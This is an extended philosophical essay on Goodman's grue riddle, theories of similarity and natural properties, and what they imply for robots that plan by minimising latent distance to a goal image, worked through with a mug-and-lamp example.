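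Any two of the images share exactly four classes, because a class that contains both can include or leave out each of the other two. This count doesn't depend on what the images show, so the goal shares four properties with the image in which only the lamp is wrong and also four with the image in which both the mug and the lamp are wrong. With n images, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes.

Most of these classes seem artificial, and we may want to count only sensible properties. The table shows how much the result depends on which properties we call sensible.

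| Image | Is the mug on the plate? | Is the lamp bright? | Are the first two answers the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | yes | yes | yes |
| Only the lamp is wrong | yes | no | no |
| Only the mug is wrong | no | yes | no |
| Both are wrong | no | no | yes |

The last image has nothing in common with the goal if we ask only the first two questions, but if we ask all three, every image except the goal agrees with it on exactly one. Someone who starts with the first and third questions can define the second in terms of them, just as Goodman's speaker defines "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen", even though the third question looks contrived. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

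One might object that a property is more than a class of things. Blumson's proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* avoids assuming that properties are just classes by starting from predicates and what they entail. For the number on a die there are six complete descriptions, from "lands one" to "lands six". Any other predicate about the number amounts to some of these joined by "or". For example, "lands on an even number" means "lands two or four or six". That makes 2⁶ = 64 predicates. A die that lands one and a die that lands two both satisfy 16 of them, and each satisfies 16 that the other does not. If we measure resemblance as the number of shared predicates divided by the number that at least one of the dice satisfies, their resemblance is 16/48, or one third, and it is the same for any two different results.

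Blumson points out that many discussions attribute the problem to things having infinitely many properties, but the result also holds when the number is finite. Digital photographs are a finite case, because each of the 150,000 or so numbers in a small colour picture can take only 256 values.

The theorem shows that any ranking of images by similarity has to give some properties more weight than others, not that all images really are equally similar. Video can justify some of this weighting. If people move the mug and adjust the lamp at separate times, the answer to the third question changes whenever either of the other answers does. It is therefore less stable from frame to frame than either of them, which is a factual reason to leave it out. But the first two questions alone still produce a tie, since the image with the wrong lamp and the image with the misplaced mug each agree with the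 goal on one of them.

### Luggage, glasses and contexts

Goodman made the same count of shared classes in an essay from the early 1970s, which appeared in French translation as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He also considered the obvious fix, comparing the importance of the shared properties instead of their number, but thought it a weak foundation because importance changes with the situation and with people's interests.

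In the example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Suppose there are three bags. The first is red, weighs 10 kilograms and is going to Rome. The second is red, weighs 25 kilograms and is going to Oslo. The third is black, weighs 10 kilograms and is going to Oslo. The bystander will pair the first bag with the second, the pilot will pair the first with the third, and an airline worker who sorts by destination will pair the second with the third, and none of them will be mistaken about the bags.

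Goodman also describes three glasses of liquid, the first two colourless and the third bright red. The first two look more alike. But the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person has good reason to group the first with the third.

Even a single quality can be ordered in more than one way. On a piano, middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but many listeners would call the two Cs more alike. We can know that pitch is a real factor without knowing which comparison to use.

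A common reply is that similarity depends on context but is perfectly well defined once we fix the context. The psychologist Amos Tversky gave an exact version in 1977. We list the features of two things that are relevant in the context and compute

similarity = θ × (shared features) − α × (features of the first alone) − β × (features of the second alone)

Each bracket stands for the total salience of those features, or how much they stand out in that context, and θ, α and β set how much each total counts. In the 2000 book *Conceptual Spaces*, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors instead models similarity with distances in several spaces, such as one for colour and one for shape. The context determines which spaces we use and how far we stretch their axes. Both models fit many of the judgements people make in experiments, so the luggage example is no reason to abandon similarity.

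Goodman would have accepted much of this. His essay compares similarity to motion, which is clear once we choose a frame of reference, and grants that similarity is clear enough in an ordinary context. But he objects that once we state exactly how two things are alike, the word "similar" adds nothing. If we say two photographs are similar in that both show a mug on a plate, we have only said that both show a mug on a plate. This objection overlooks that a planner also needs to measure how badly each failed attempt failed, but it is right that whether two things count as similar depends on the respect we choose.

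The reply successfully defends similarity, but it does not supply the context. The salience of each feature is an input to Tversky's formula, and the stretching of the axes is an input to Gärdenfors's spaces. The same photograph of a mug can come from someone laying the table for breakfast or from a photographer matching a catalogue, and the two have different contexts.

Tversky's formula also allows similarity to depend on the direction of comparison. If α and β differ, one thing can be more similar to a second than the second is to the first, as often happens when people compare countries. Latent distance is the same in both directions, so a robot gets the same penalty for adding a spoon that is absent from the goal image as for removing one that is present in it, even if the owner minds only the missing spoon.

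### Naturalness or importance

Some philosophers try to avoid weights by denying that every predicate corresponds to a real property. On this view we can go on counting, as long as we count only the properties on a shorter list. Blumson tests several such lists and finds that they fail in different ways:

- We could drop the properties that nothing has, such as being faster than light. But any property that two things share is a property that something has, so the counts for two real things stay the same and their resemblance is still one third.
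- We could keep only complete descriptions. Each thing then has exactly one property, and two different things have none in common, so their resemblance is always zero.
- The philosopher David Armstrong held that if being red and being square are properties, and something is both, then being red and square is a property too, but that being red or square is not. The trouble is that "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square". It therefore joins two properties with "or", which Armstrong's rule forbids. The rules are consistent only if each thing has a single property, and then the resemblance between different things is zero again.

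Blumson himself proposes keeping all the properties and giving them different weights. A short list is then a special case, in which the listed properties have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. This is useful for thinking about encoders because it puts their two effects on one scale, with a weight of 0 for differences they ignore and larger weights for differences they keep.

Logic places some limits on the weights. According to Blumson, "red and square" should weigh at least as much as "red", and "red or square" should weigh no more than "red", because things that are red or square can be very unlike each other. Similarly, "red or orange" should weigh more than "yellow or purple". But these limits relate a compound property to its parts or to other compounds, so they don't settle whether "the mug is on the plate" weighs more than "the lamp is bright".

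The proposal also has trouble with quantities. A 2-kilogram object is more similar to a 3-kilogram object than to a 10-kilogram one, so the shared property of weighing between 1 and 4 kilograms should add to the first pair's similarity. But then so must weighing between 1 and 3.5 kilograms, between 1 and 3.4, and so on, which makes the total infinite. Latent distance avoids this because it uses one difference for each coordinate instead of a list of shared properties, but each difference still needs a weight.

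Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Goodman took them to reflect how important a property is to someone, while David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Blumson doesn't choose between these views, because the logical limits apply under both. Similarly, the rules of probability hold whether a probability measures someone's confidence or an objective chance.

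If each difference has a weight in nature, and those weights are the right ones for judging whether a robot has done what its owner asked, then evidence could determine the latent distance and a visual goal could be value-free. If the weights instead reflect what is important to someone, they depend on a judgement about what matters, even when every factor in the latent is real.

### A mug, a lamp and two outcomes

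Suppose the robot can bring about one of two outcomes. Outcome A leaves the mug 4 centimetres from its place and the lamp exactly right. Outcome B leaves the mug 1 centimetre from its place and the lamp's dial 6 units off. Each coordinate follows one real factor, and the world model predicts both outcomes perfectly.

With equal weights, A's penalty is 4² + 0² = 16 and B's is 1² + 6² = 37, so the robot chooses A. If we halve the lamp axis, so that 6 units on the dial become 3 in the latent, A's penalty is still 16 but B's falls to 1² + 3² = 10, and the robot chooses B. The choice changes when we shrink the lamp axis below about 65% of its original length. Both latents record the same facts about the mug and the lamp, and we can convert either into the other.

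With equal weights, the robot's choice depends on the units, so equal weights are not neutral. If we measure the mug's position in millimetres and leave the dial alone, A has a penalty of 40² = 1,600 and B has a penalty of 10² + 6² = 136. The robot now chooses B, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. A centimetre and a unit on a dial measure different things, so we can't say that they count equally until we decide how many units of light count as much as a centimetre.

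Statisticians often remove units by dividing each difference by the spread of that factor in the data, which here means its standard deviation. The result then depends on the recordings:

| Spread of mug positions | Spread of lamp settings | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 6 units | (4/2)² = 4 | (1/2)² + (6/6)² = 1.25 | B |
| 4 cm | 1 unit | (4/4)² = 1 | (1/4)² + (6/1)² ≈ 36.1 | A |

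The first row might describe a home where the mug stays near one spot and people adjust the lamp all day. The second might describe a studio where the mug moves around under a nearly constant light. In general, the robot chooses B if the spread of the lamp settings, in units, is more than about 1.55 times the spread of the mug positions, in centimetres. A robot trained in the home and one trained in the studio will therefore choose differently when given the same goal image in the same kitchen, even though both have learned the true factors.

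This rule relies on a fact, the spread of the lamp settings, and doesn't require anyone to judge how important the light is. Someone could therefore defend it as value-free, but other rules are just as factual and give different answers. Suppose the mug can stand anywhere along 100 centimetres of shelf and the dial runs from 0 to 100. If we divide each error by the full range of its factor, the robot chooses A. Suppose the camera can detect movements as small as 0.1 centimetres and changes in the light as small as 1 unit. If we divide by these smallest detectable differences instead, the robot chooses B. Evidence can establish the spread, the range and the smallest detectable difference, but we still need a reason to use one of them to measure how far the robot is from its goal.

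Knowing the factors does settle some comparisons. An outcome C that leaves the mug 1 centimetre off and the lamp exactly right is at least as close to the goal as A and B on both factors, so its penalty cannot be higher than theirs with any non-negative weights. Likewise, an outcome that matches the goal in every factor is best under any such weights.

But such clear cases become rare as the number of factors grows. If each of two outcomes is equally likely to be closer on any factor, and the factors are independent, the chance that one outcome is closer on all N factors is 2/2ᴺ. That is 1 in 2 for two factors and 1 in 128 for eight. In most other cases, a planner has to trade one kind of error against another.

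### What optimal planning in the true factors guarantees

Klindt and colleagues proved that planning in recovered factors can be optimal, but the result depends on the cost as well as the factors. Their Theorem 4 applies when the latent is a rotation or reflection of the true factors and the cost stays the same when we rotate the situation and the goal together. The squared distance to the goal is such a cost.

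In the proof, any sequence of actions leads through a series of situations, and the latents of these situations are a rotated copy of the series of true factors. Rotation doesn't affect the cost, so a plan has the same expected cost whether we compute it from the latents or the true factors. This holds for every plan, so the plan with the lowest expected cost is also the same, and the engineer can find it without knowing the angle of the rotation.

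The condition on the cost is what matters for the mug and the lamp. Consider a cost of the form

w₁ × (position error)² + w₂ × (brightness error)²

A rotation by 90 degrees swaps the two errors and flips the sign of one, so the cost stays the same only if w₁ and w₂ are equal. A cost that depends on the mug and not the lamp has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the theorem does not cover it.

The factors in the theorem are also standardised, so each has a spread of 1. An encoder trained with LeWorldModel's bell-shaped target divides each factor by its spread, as in the table above. If the home and the studio both fit the theorem's assumptions, the theorem guarantees that each robot plans optimally for the standardised distance in its own recordings, so one correctly chooses B and the other A. The theorem shows that the encoder adds no further error to a cost that treats all standardised factors alike,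 but it gives no reason to want that cost.

An engineer can set unequal weights on the learned coordinates, but Klindt and colleagues note that these weights "silently" apply to a rotated version of the true factors. In standard control problems with squared costs, rotating the weights along with the latent leaves the best plan unchanged. However, the engineer must know the rotation to convert weights on the true factors this way.

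A few labels, or a method such as DSReg, may reveal the true factors. The engineer can then put all the weight on the mug and none on the lamp, but could just as easily do the opposite. Knowing the factors lets the engineer state either preference precisely.

Klindt and colleagues tested planning on the simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist. They chose 30 random pairs of start and goal poses, drew a straight line between each pair's latents, and looked up the arm pose that best matched each point on the line. They divided the length of this path through the joint angles by the length of the direct path, so a perfect score is 1. An encoder trained on poses drawn from a bell curve did about as well as planning with the true angles. An encoder trained on recordings of a purposeful arm produced longer, curved paths.

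This measure counts a degree at the shoulder and a degree at the wrist equally, but they matter differently to someone who cares where the tip of the arm ends up. If both segments are the same length and the arm is straight, a small turn of the shoulder moves the tip twice as far as the same turn of the wrist, so it should count four times as much in a squared distance. The experiment supports the theorem under its assumed cost function, but did not test a task in which one joint matters more than the other.

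The number of coordinates in a latent also affects the weights. An encoder with fewer coordinates than there are factors drops some of the factors, which gives them a weight of 0. If an encoder could keep only one factor in the kitchen and kept the mug's position, the robot would choose B, with a penalty of 1, over A, with a penalty of 16. If the encoder kept the brightness instead, the robot would choose A, with a penalty of 0, over B, with a penalty of 36.

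Klindt and colleagues observed this dropping in a test with eight factors. All eight had the same distribution and changed at the same speed, so neither of these can explain which ones survived. Engineers can at least detect the shortage without labels. They can calculate how many directions the latents effectively use, with the formula

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_M)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_M²)

where M is the number of coordinates and each λ is the variance of the latents in one of their main directions. In the tests, this number equalled M until there were more coordinates than factors, and then fell below it. An encoder that uses every coordinate fully may therefore be too small, but the formula doesn't reveal what is missing.

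Extra coordinates can distort the weights too. In a test with two factors, the encoder filled its spare coordinates with nonlinear functions of factors it had already recorded. Suppose an encoder records the standardised brightness z and also, in a spare coordinate, (z² − 1)/√2. A change in brightness from 0 to 2 should add 4 to the squared distance, but the spare coordinate adds another 8. That change in the lamp's brightness now counts three times as much, although the spare coordinate adds no new information about it. In a second simulated world, most spare coordinates stayed nearly constant and had little effect.

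### Does keeping everything make an encoder neutral?

Keeping every factor avoids the judgement that some don't matter, but it can still make some differences count more than others. The plainest example is comparing the pixels directly, with no encoder. Suppose a brighter lamp changes all 50,176 pixels of a grey photograph by a tenth of their range, while moving the mug changes 1,000 pixels by half their range. The lamp adds about 502 to the squared distance and the mug adds 250. The lamp counts about twice as much because it affects a larger area of the picture, which has nothing to do with what the owner wants.

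Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, tested a more advanced lossless encoder. A normalizing flow is a network that can run in both directions, so it can turn an image into a latent and back into exactly the same image. In their main tests, the image and the latent each had 27,648 numbers. A second network predicts a probability distribution for the next latent from earlier latents and the robot's action.

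Training maximises the probability density that the two networks together give to the next image. This is the density of the next latent multiplied by a correction for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes the space of images around that point. Suppose we stretch one coordinate to ten times its length and adjust the predictor to match. The predicted distribution now covers ten times the distance, so its density falls to a tenth, while the correction becomes ten times larger. These changes cancel out, so training gives the stretched and unstretched latents the same score, even though differences along the stretched coordinate now count a hundred times as much in the squared distance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stretching an axis can change which plan ranks first while leaving every reconstructed image perfect.

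For this reason they added a term that reshapes the latents. Another network predicts from two successive latents which action the robot took between them, and the term rewards the encoder for making this prediction easy. This encourages the encoder to represent the effects of actions clearly. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, the planner succeeded 86% of the time with this term and 34% without it.

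Both encoders were lossless, so the drop cannot come from missing information about the image. The gap of 52 percentage points is large, but each result comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain how much of the gap would remain in repeated runs. The term may also have made the next latent easier to predict, so the distances may not have caused the whole drop. But the latents did become more regular with the term. When Li and colleagues varied the action in even steps from one starting point, the predicted latents formed a neater grid.

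A lossless latent can work very well without the extra term if it is given another way to score outcomes. In the video game Flappy Bird, a player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. Li and colleagues trained the flow without the extra term, froze it, and then trained a small network on top to predict rewards, which they set at 1 point for passing a pipe, 0.1 for surviving a step and −1 for a collision. The planner used these predictions instead of the distance to a goal image, and it passed 100 pipes in all ten test games. This is good evidence that the latent contained what the planner needed, but the rewards people had chosen determined what counted as doing well.

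In another of their tests, a simulated robot arm had to put a white mug on a plate, almost the same task as in the running example. Each of the 50 scenes had 50 possible action sequences, at least one of which worked. Of the 2,500 sequences, 651 succeeded, so a random choice would work about 26% of the time. The flow, this time with the extra term, predicted where each sequence would end and selected the one whose predicted end had the smallest latent distance to the goal image. Over three training runs, the selected sequence succeeded 46% of the time on average.

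Li and colleagues then replaced prediction with the simulator's record of how each sequence ended. They encoded the final images and ranked the sequences by their distance to the goal. The top sequence now succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 45% for LeWorldModel and 50% for a third system. All three did much better than chance, so latent distance carries information about success. But even with perfect knowledge of the outcomes and an encoder that loses nothing, the robot chose a failing sequence almost half the time when a successful one was available.

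Part of this gap arises because the simulator counted a sequence as successful if the mug was correctly in place at any step, while the distance used only the last image. A robot could therefore succeed and then move away from the pictured situation. The goal image was also the final frame of one successful run, so it showed where the arm had finished as well as where the mug was. If a robot put the mug on the plate but left its arm somewhere else, it would meet the task's criterion, but its last image would still be far from the goal image. In one scene, the sequence with the smallest distance failed and the one ranked fourth succeeded. Li and colleagues suggest using scores that take the task into account, which requires someone to specify the task in more detail than the goal image does.

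## Are some properties marked out by nature?

In the 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine answered Goodman's riddle by arguing that green things form a kind and grue things do not. He held that a predicate is projectible if it picks out a kind, and that the members of a kind are similar to one another. Any two green emeralds are alike in colour, whereas a green emerald examined yesterday and a blue one dug up tomorrow are both grue but differ in colour. If things fall into kinds regardless of anyone's interests, those kinds may also determine which differences between a kitchen and its photograph count.

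Quine applied the same idea to a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is an instance of the second sentence. Yet a green leaf seems to be no evidence about ravens. Quine explained this by arguing that non-black things are too miscellaneous to be a kind. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) suggests that AI should evade the problem of natural kinds rather than solve it. Evading it is hard in goal-image planning, because a latent distance is already a standard of similarity.

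### Do evolution and science find the right kinds?

People need some sense of similarity before they can learn anything. A child who learns "yellow" from a few examples must already find some new things more like the examples than others. Quine therefore thought that our standard of similarity was partly innate, and that natural selection had made it fairly reliable because animals that grouped things badly formed bad expectations and left fewer descendants. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he adds that this sense changes and multiplies as a person matures, until scientific theory supplies standards of its own. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but it is more closely related to the kangaroo.

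But selection favours groupings that are useful to an animal, and these may not be important in nature. Quine acknowledged this when he called colour "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". *Simple Colours* (Nathan 2009) quotes this remark and reports that most philosophers would accept at least the second half. *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color* describes views on which external objects have no colours at all, and others on which an object's colour consists in its effects on perceivers. If one of these views is right, nature by itself does not mark out green as a kind.

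A defender can reply that expectations are useful only when they come true. A bird that avoids green berries because they once made it ill benefits only if greenness goes with poison in those bushes. Selection is therefore evidence of real regularities, though mainly of those that mattered to our ancestors. Quine relied on science to find the rest. Hubálek (2025) quotes a note in which Quine wrote that natural selection "dissolves realism and idealism into each other", which fits the idea that our kinds depend on both the world and the creatures that sort it.

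This seems to be enough reason to prefer green to grue, but it helps less when two good standards disagree. For example, a pilot might group luggage by weight, while an airline worker groups it by destination. Both standards rest on facts, and the history of our senses doesn't determine which kind of standard a robot should apply to the photograph.

### Sparse and abundant properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argued that the difference between green and grue lies in the world itself, without appealing to evolution. He used "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous. Any two things share infinitely many properties in this sense, whether they are perfect copies or utterly unlike. Lewis argued that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties also account for what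 things can cause. There are, roughly, just enough natural properties to describe the world completely.

Naturalness comes in degrees. In the examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being green is more natural than being grue. Philosophers who use "natural" in this sense, which doesn't mean untouched by people, hold that the ranking would be the same if intelligent life had never existed.

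Lewis later proposed that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties. Suppose that defining "green" or "blue" in those terms takes 20 symbols each, and defining "examined before midnight" takes 10. The definition of "grue" uses each colour once and the time twice, so it takes 60 symbols plus the connecting words. Goodman's imagined speaker can still treat "grue" as a basic word and define "green" from it, but this no longer restores the symmetry, because Lewis requires the basic words to stand for perfectly natural properties and "grue" doesn't stand for one.

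This measure should separate "green" from "grue", but it may fail to. Surfaces can be green in countless ways, and if a definition of "green" in the terms of physics is infinitely long, so is the definition of "grue", and the two tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who accept naturalness still treat length of definition as a rough guide.

It is also unclear how anyone would know which properties are natural. Lewis expected physics to identify them, so a full list would require a finished physics. Critics such as Bas van Fraassen object that scientists could reason impeccably, reach a completely true theory, and still be wrong that its basic terms stand for natural properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that if the possibility of error ruled out knowledge, we would know almost nothing. It adds that words refer to natural properties more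 easily than to unnatural ones, so such a mistake would happen only in unusual circumstances. The first point is sound, but the second helps only someone who already accepts Lewis's account of how words get their meanings.

Luigi Scorzato raises a more practical objection in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. Our main reason for calling quarks natural is that they appear in our best theories, so we can't then use naturalness to decide which theories are best.

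Naturalness also matches projectibility less closely than the emerald example suggests. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that the word "jade" covers two different minerals, which suggests that being jade is less natural than being turquoise. But before the discovery, it would have been odd to generalise more cautiously about jade than about turquoise. Similarly, being electrically charged seems more natural than being green, yet we don't need more evidence to conclude that all emeralds are green than to conclude that all emeralds are charged.

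In *Realism and the Absence of Value*, the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta asks why naturalness should matter at all. Dasgupta calls this "the problem of missing value" and suggests returning to a view like Goodman's, on which we project our categories onto a world that has none built in. The argument uses an invented feature, "graturalness", which grue has to a higher degree than green. If someone says we should reason with natural properties because they make things similar, Dasgupta can answer that gratural properties make things "grimilar", and ask why similarity is better than grimilarity.

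Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, sketches a reply on which scientists ought to look for simple laws about natural properties because our world has many true laws of that sort. We could define a rival "ought" in terms of grue-like properties, but it would be far less natural than the real one, so its existence doesn't make the real one arbitrary. The reply uses naturalness to defend naturalness, but Sider aims only to show that someone who already believes in naturalness can reasonably resist the objection, not to persuade Dasgupta.

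Sider also agrees with Dasgupta that anyone who believes in natural properties must believe that it is objectively better to theorise in terms of them. An engineer who appeals to naturalness to choose an encoder therefore relies on a value judgement, though one about how to form beliefs rather than how a kitchen should look.

### Grue and what we can measure

In 1990 Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical test for natural properties, using the conceptual spaces in which he models similarity as distance. A natural property fills a convex region of such a space, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Suppose we describe each emerald by the wavelength of the light it reflects and the time when someone first examines it:

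| Stone | Wavelength | First examined | Colour | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 540 nanometres | 1 hour before midnight | green | yes |
| Second | 460 nanometres | 5 hours after midnight | blue | yes |
| A third of the way from the first to the second | about 513 nanometres | 1 hour after midnight | green | no |

The third stone lies between two grue stones but isn't grue, so grue fails the test. Green passes, because anything between two green stones in this space is green.

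This result depends on the axes. If we replace colour with an axis that runs from grue to bleen, the grue stones lie together and the green ones are separated. We therefore need an independent reason to prefer the first set of axes, and Scorzato finds one in measurement. A single direct measurement gives one value with a margin of error, such as 20 degrees plus or minus 1, rather than two separate possibilities, such as about 20 degrees or about 30.

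Suppose we measure a stone as green, give or take 10 nanometres, at midnight, give or take a minute. On the axes of colour and time, the result is a single box. On the axes of grue and time, the box splits in two, because the stone is grue if we saw it just before midnight and bleen if we saw it just after. We could draw a larger box around both pieces, but it would include possibilities we have excluded, such as a blue stone before midnight. A smaller box would imply more precision than our instruments have.

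Scorzato uses this to define a measure of simplicity that can't be manipulated by inventing words. Without some restriction, we could define a symbol Ξ so that any theory, however complicated, becomes the short statement Ξ = 0. Scorzato therefore measures a theory's complexity by the length of its shortest formulation, but allows only formulations that are logically equivalent to the original, permit the same measurements with the same precision, and list the quantities they treat as directly measurable. In general we can't measure Ξ directly with a single margin of error, so Ξ = 0 doesn't qualify. A theory about grue has to list colour and time and then also define grue, which makes it more complex than a theory about green.

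The camera that swaps its green and blue channels at midnight is not a counterexample, though it seems to detect grue directly. Its clock has a margin of error too, so close to midnight it would be less accurate than an ordinary camera with a separate clock. Scorzato argues that a grue detector could match the precision of that ordinary setup only if it responded to some new physical quantity. The theory would need this quantity as well as colour, because it must also describe things that stay green through midnight. We are free to choose a theory's basic words, but that choice doesn't affect what is measurable.

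This is a good answer for grue, but what can be measured directly still depends on the instrument in milder ways, and this matters for robots. Scorzato treats the choice of direct measurements as part of each theory, and calls the exact boundary largely conventional. A robot with only a camera records brightness directly but must infer a mug's weight, while a robot with a force sensor in its wrist can measure the weight. A goal that is simple to state for one robot may therefore need an extra step for the other.

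Physics limits some strange concepts, but others fail because of what people decide is worth recording. Years after midnight, nobody can tell whether a green emerald is grue or bleen unless somebody wrote down when it was first seen. Scorzato gives a second example, the satirical theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could define "Ξ-people" as everyone except those supposed liars, and then say "Ξ-people rarely lie", which is as short as "people rarely lie". But to use this concept as precisely as we use "people", researchers would have to ask in every survey, on any subject, whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld. They don't ask, because they don't consider the answer useful.

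### A viewpoint without a clock

Another argument starts from the observer. We can think of colour vision as a procedure that takes in light and gives out a colour. If time is not among its inputs, it gives the same answer for the same wavelength at any hour. If a second procedure agrees with it before midnight and disagrees afterwards, at least one of the two must use time as an input. Whether a procedure uses time does not depend on whether we describe it in English or in the language of grue and bleen.

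People can't tell by introspection whether their vision contains a hidden clock, but evolution makes one unlikely. An animal that has to distinguish edible blue berries from poisonous green ones benefits from a steady response to each wavelength. A switch at one arbitrary midnight would add machinery with no benefit. The viewpoint from which emeralds look green is therefore more likely to be the neutral one.

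One can object that this argument uses induction to defend induction. It assumes that wavelength stays constant, whereas someone who thinks in terms of grue could define a "grue-length" that stays constant when wavelength changes at midnight. This objection would defeat the argument as a reply to Hume. But Goodman asked how to tell good generalisations from bad ones, given that we make some, and we can use what we know about eyes and berries in answering that question. The conclusion is only that green is more likely to be neutral.

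An encoder that receives single photographs has no direct information about time either, though morning light in a picture can indicate it. The argument does not extend easily from time to other factors. An encoder that ignores the direction of a mug's handle is neutral in the same sense, but a photographer who has to match a catalogue needs an encoder that registers the direction. Human vision has biases of this kind too. A white mug looks white at noon and by lamplight because the visual system largely discounts the colour of the light. This helps people recognise mugs but hinders anyone who wants to reproduce the light.

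### From natural properties to the things people want

Suppose one of these replies succeeds, and green is preferable to grue for reasons unrelated to human interests. A robot's designer could then reject the strangest of the conditions that fit the photograph of the white mug, the one that mentions noon.

Lewis applied naturalness to desires as well as beliefs. Anyone's behaviour is compatible with very strange desires, but Lewis held that we should interpret people as wanting the more natural thing unless something they say or do counts against it. For example, we assume that someone wants a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. A person could have the second desire, but they would have to go out of their way to have it.

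Naturalness also helps to mark out objects. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at the edge of the cat but not at the edge of the chunk. For the same reason, a mug is a better candidate for the object of a goal than half a mug plus the air beside it. So an encoder that represents mugs and plates as separate things need not be reflecting anyone's taste.

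But many things people want are not very natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups being a cappuccino with being grue, and contrasts both with consisting entirely of carbon dioxide. Lewis lists "owned by Fred" with "grue" among the supposed properties that a sparse theory would reject. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) argues that even chairs, houses and fruit are not natural kinds in the narrow sense, in which common properties unite the members. A tidy table, a person's own mug and a safe distance are no better candidates for natural kinds.

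A robot that gave more weight to more natural properties could therefore get such goals wrong. Suppose someone photographs a favourite mug and later chips it. A new mug from the same factory now matches the photograph in shape, mass and material, while the old one is a few grams too light. If only those properties count, the new mug is closer to the goal, but the owner may want the old one.

A defender can answer that all these goals are built from natural properties, and this is probably right. A tidy table is an arrangement of objects with sizes and positions, and a person's own mug is the one with a particular history. If the natural properties are enough to describe the world completely, two tables can't differ in tidiness without differing in some natural property somewhere. But on this view every property is built from natural ones, including grue, so someone still has to choose which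 combination is the goal.

Many goals fit a photograph even if we allow only simple combinations of properties. Suppose the photograph records ten natural properties of a scene, and consider only goals that name one or more of the ten and require the robot to match them. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 such goals. None contains an "or" or a "not", and the photographed scene meets them all.

If we rank these goals by length, the ten shortest each require only one property, such as the presence of something white. A goal this short requires very little, whereas a short scientific hypothesis can be bold, since "all emeralds are green" covers every emerald there will ever be. Lewis's theory of laws of nature avoids a similar problem by balancing simplicity against strength. The strongest of the 1,023 goals requires the robot to match all ten properties, even the crumbs, and the naturalness of the properties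 doesn't determine how many of them the goal should include.

Gärdenfors's test doesn't pick out the wanted combination either. Suppose a child is safe one metre to the left or right of a hot stove. The point halfway between those positions is on the stove, so the safe positions don't form a convex region. We can repair this by using distance from the stove as the axis, because "one metre or more" is an unbroken range. But we still need a reason to choose one metre. Physics and medicine may be able to supply the chance of a burn at each distance, say 4% at half a metre, 1% at one metre and 0.25% at two. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how bad a burn is and how much the family needs the space.

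Naturalness doesn't settle how to weight the mug's position against the lamp's brightness either, since both are physical quantities. Scorzato describes a similar trade-off between scientific theories. If one theory is more precise and another covers a wider range of phenomena, Scorzato's rule keeps both, and the choice between them depends on what someone needs the theory for. Scorzato also says the account isn't meant to determine which topics are relevant.

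Two of Sider's examples help to show when naturalness can settle what a word means. "Lithium-minus" is an invented property that belongs to all lithium except a single atom on Mars. We can dismiss it as a meaning for "lithium" because it is so unnatural. Sider also discusses the dispute about whether an "appletini", a sweet apple drink in a V-shaped glass, is a martini. Neither the strict nor the loose meaning of "martini" need be more natural than the other, so the meaning speakers adopt may reflect their interests, their values or an arbitrary choice. The condition about noon is like lithium-minus. The question of what counts as a tidy table is more like the martini dispute, since one person may accept cups stacked in the middle and another may want them in the cupboard.

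Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, reads Goodman as claiming only that some kinds are relevant to particular purposes, but points out that facts about nature may make them relevant. If someone wants to prevent burns, distance from the stove is relevant because of how heat behaves, whatever they think about distance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that certain moral realists may hold that goodness is perfectly natural, in Lewis's sense. If they are right, nature might mark out which of the 1,023 goals is best, as well as which emeralds are green. A robot's designer who could discover this would have an objective standard for the goal, but it would not be value-free, because it would be a standard of goodness.

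## Do symmetry, control or agreement between models pick out what matters?

Lewis wanted natural properties that could describe the whole universe, but a robot may need much less. Machine-learning researchers have looked for privileged factors in the ways a scene can change while its objects stay the same, in what a robot's actions affect, and in the descriptions that separately trained models share. For each proposal, we can ask whether it selects factors without a human choice and whether it gives any reason to include them in a goal.

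### Symmetry

A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same. For example, an apple is still an apple after somebody moves it from a table to a bag. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) uses symmetries to define precisely what it means for a latent to separate the factors of a scene.

Their example is a grid with one object, which can move horizontally or vertically and change colour in steps around a colour wheel. If it leaves at one edge, it returns at the opposite one. The possible changes form a group, which means that any two in a row are equivalent to a single change in the group, and every change can be undone. This group decomposes into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A latent is disentangled relative to that decomposition if it divides into three parts and each kind of change alters only its own part.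 A part can have several coordinates.

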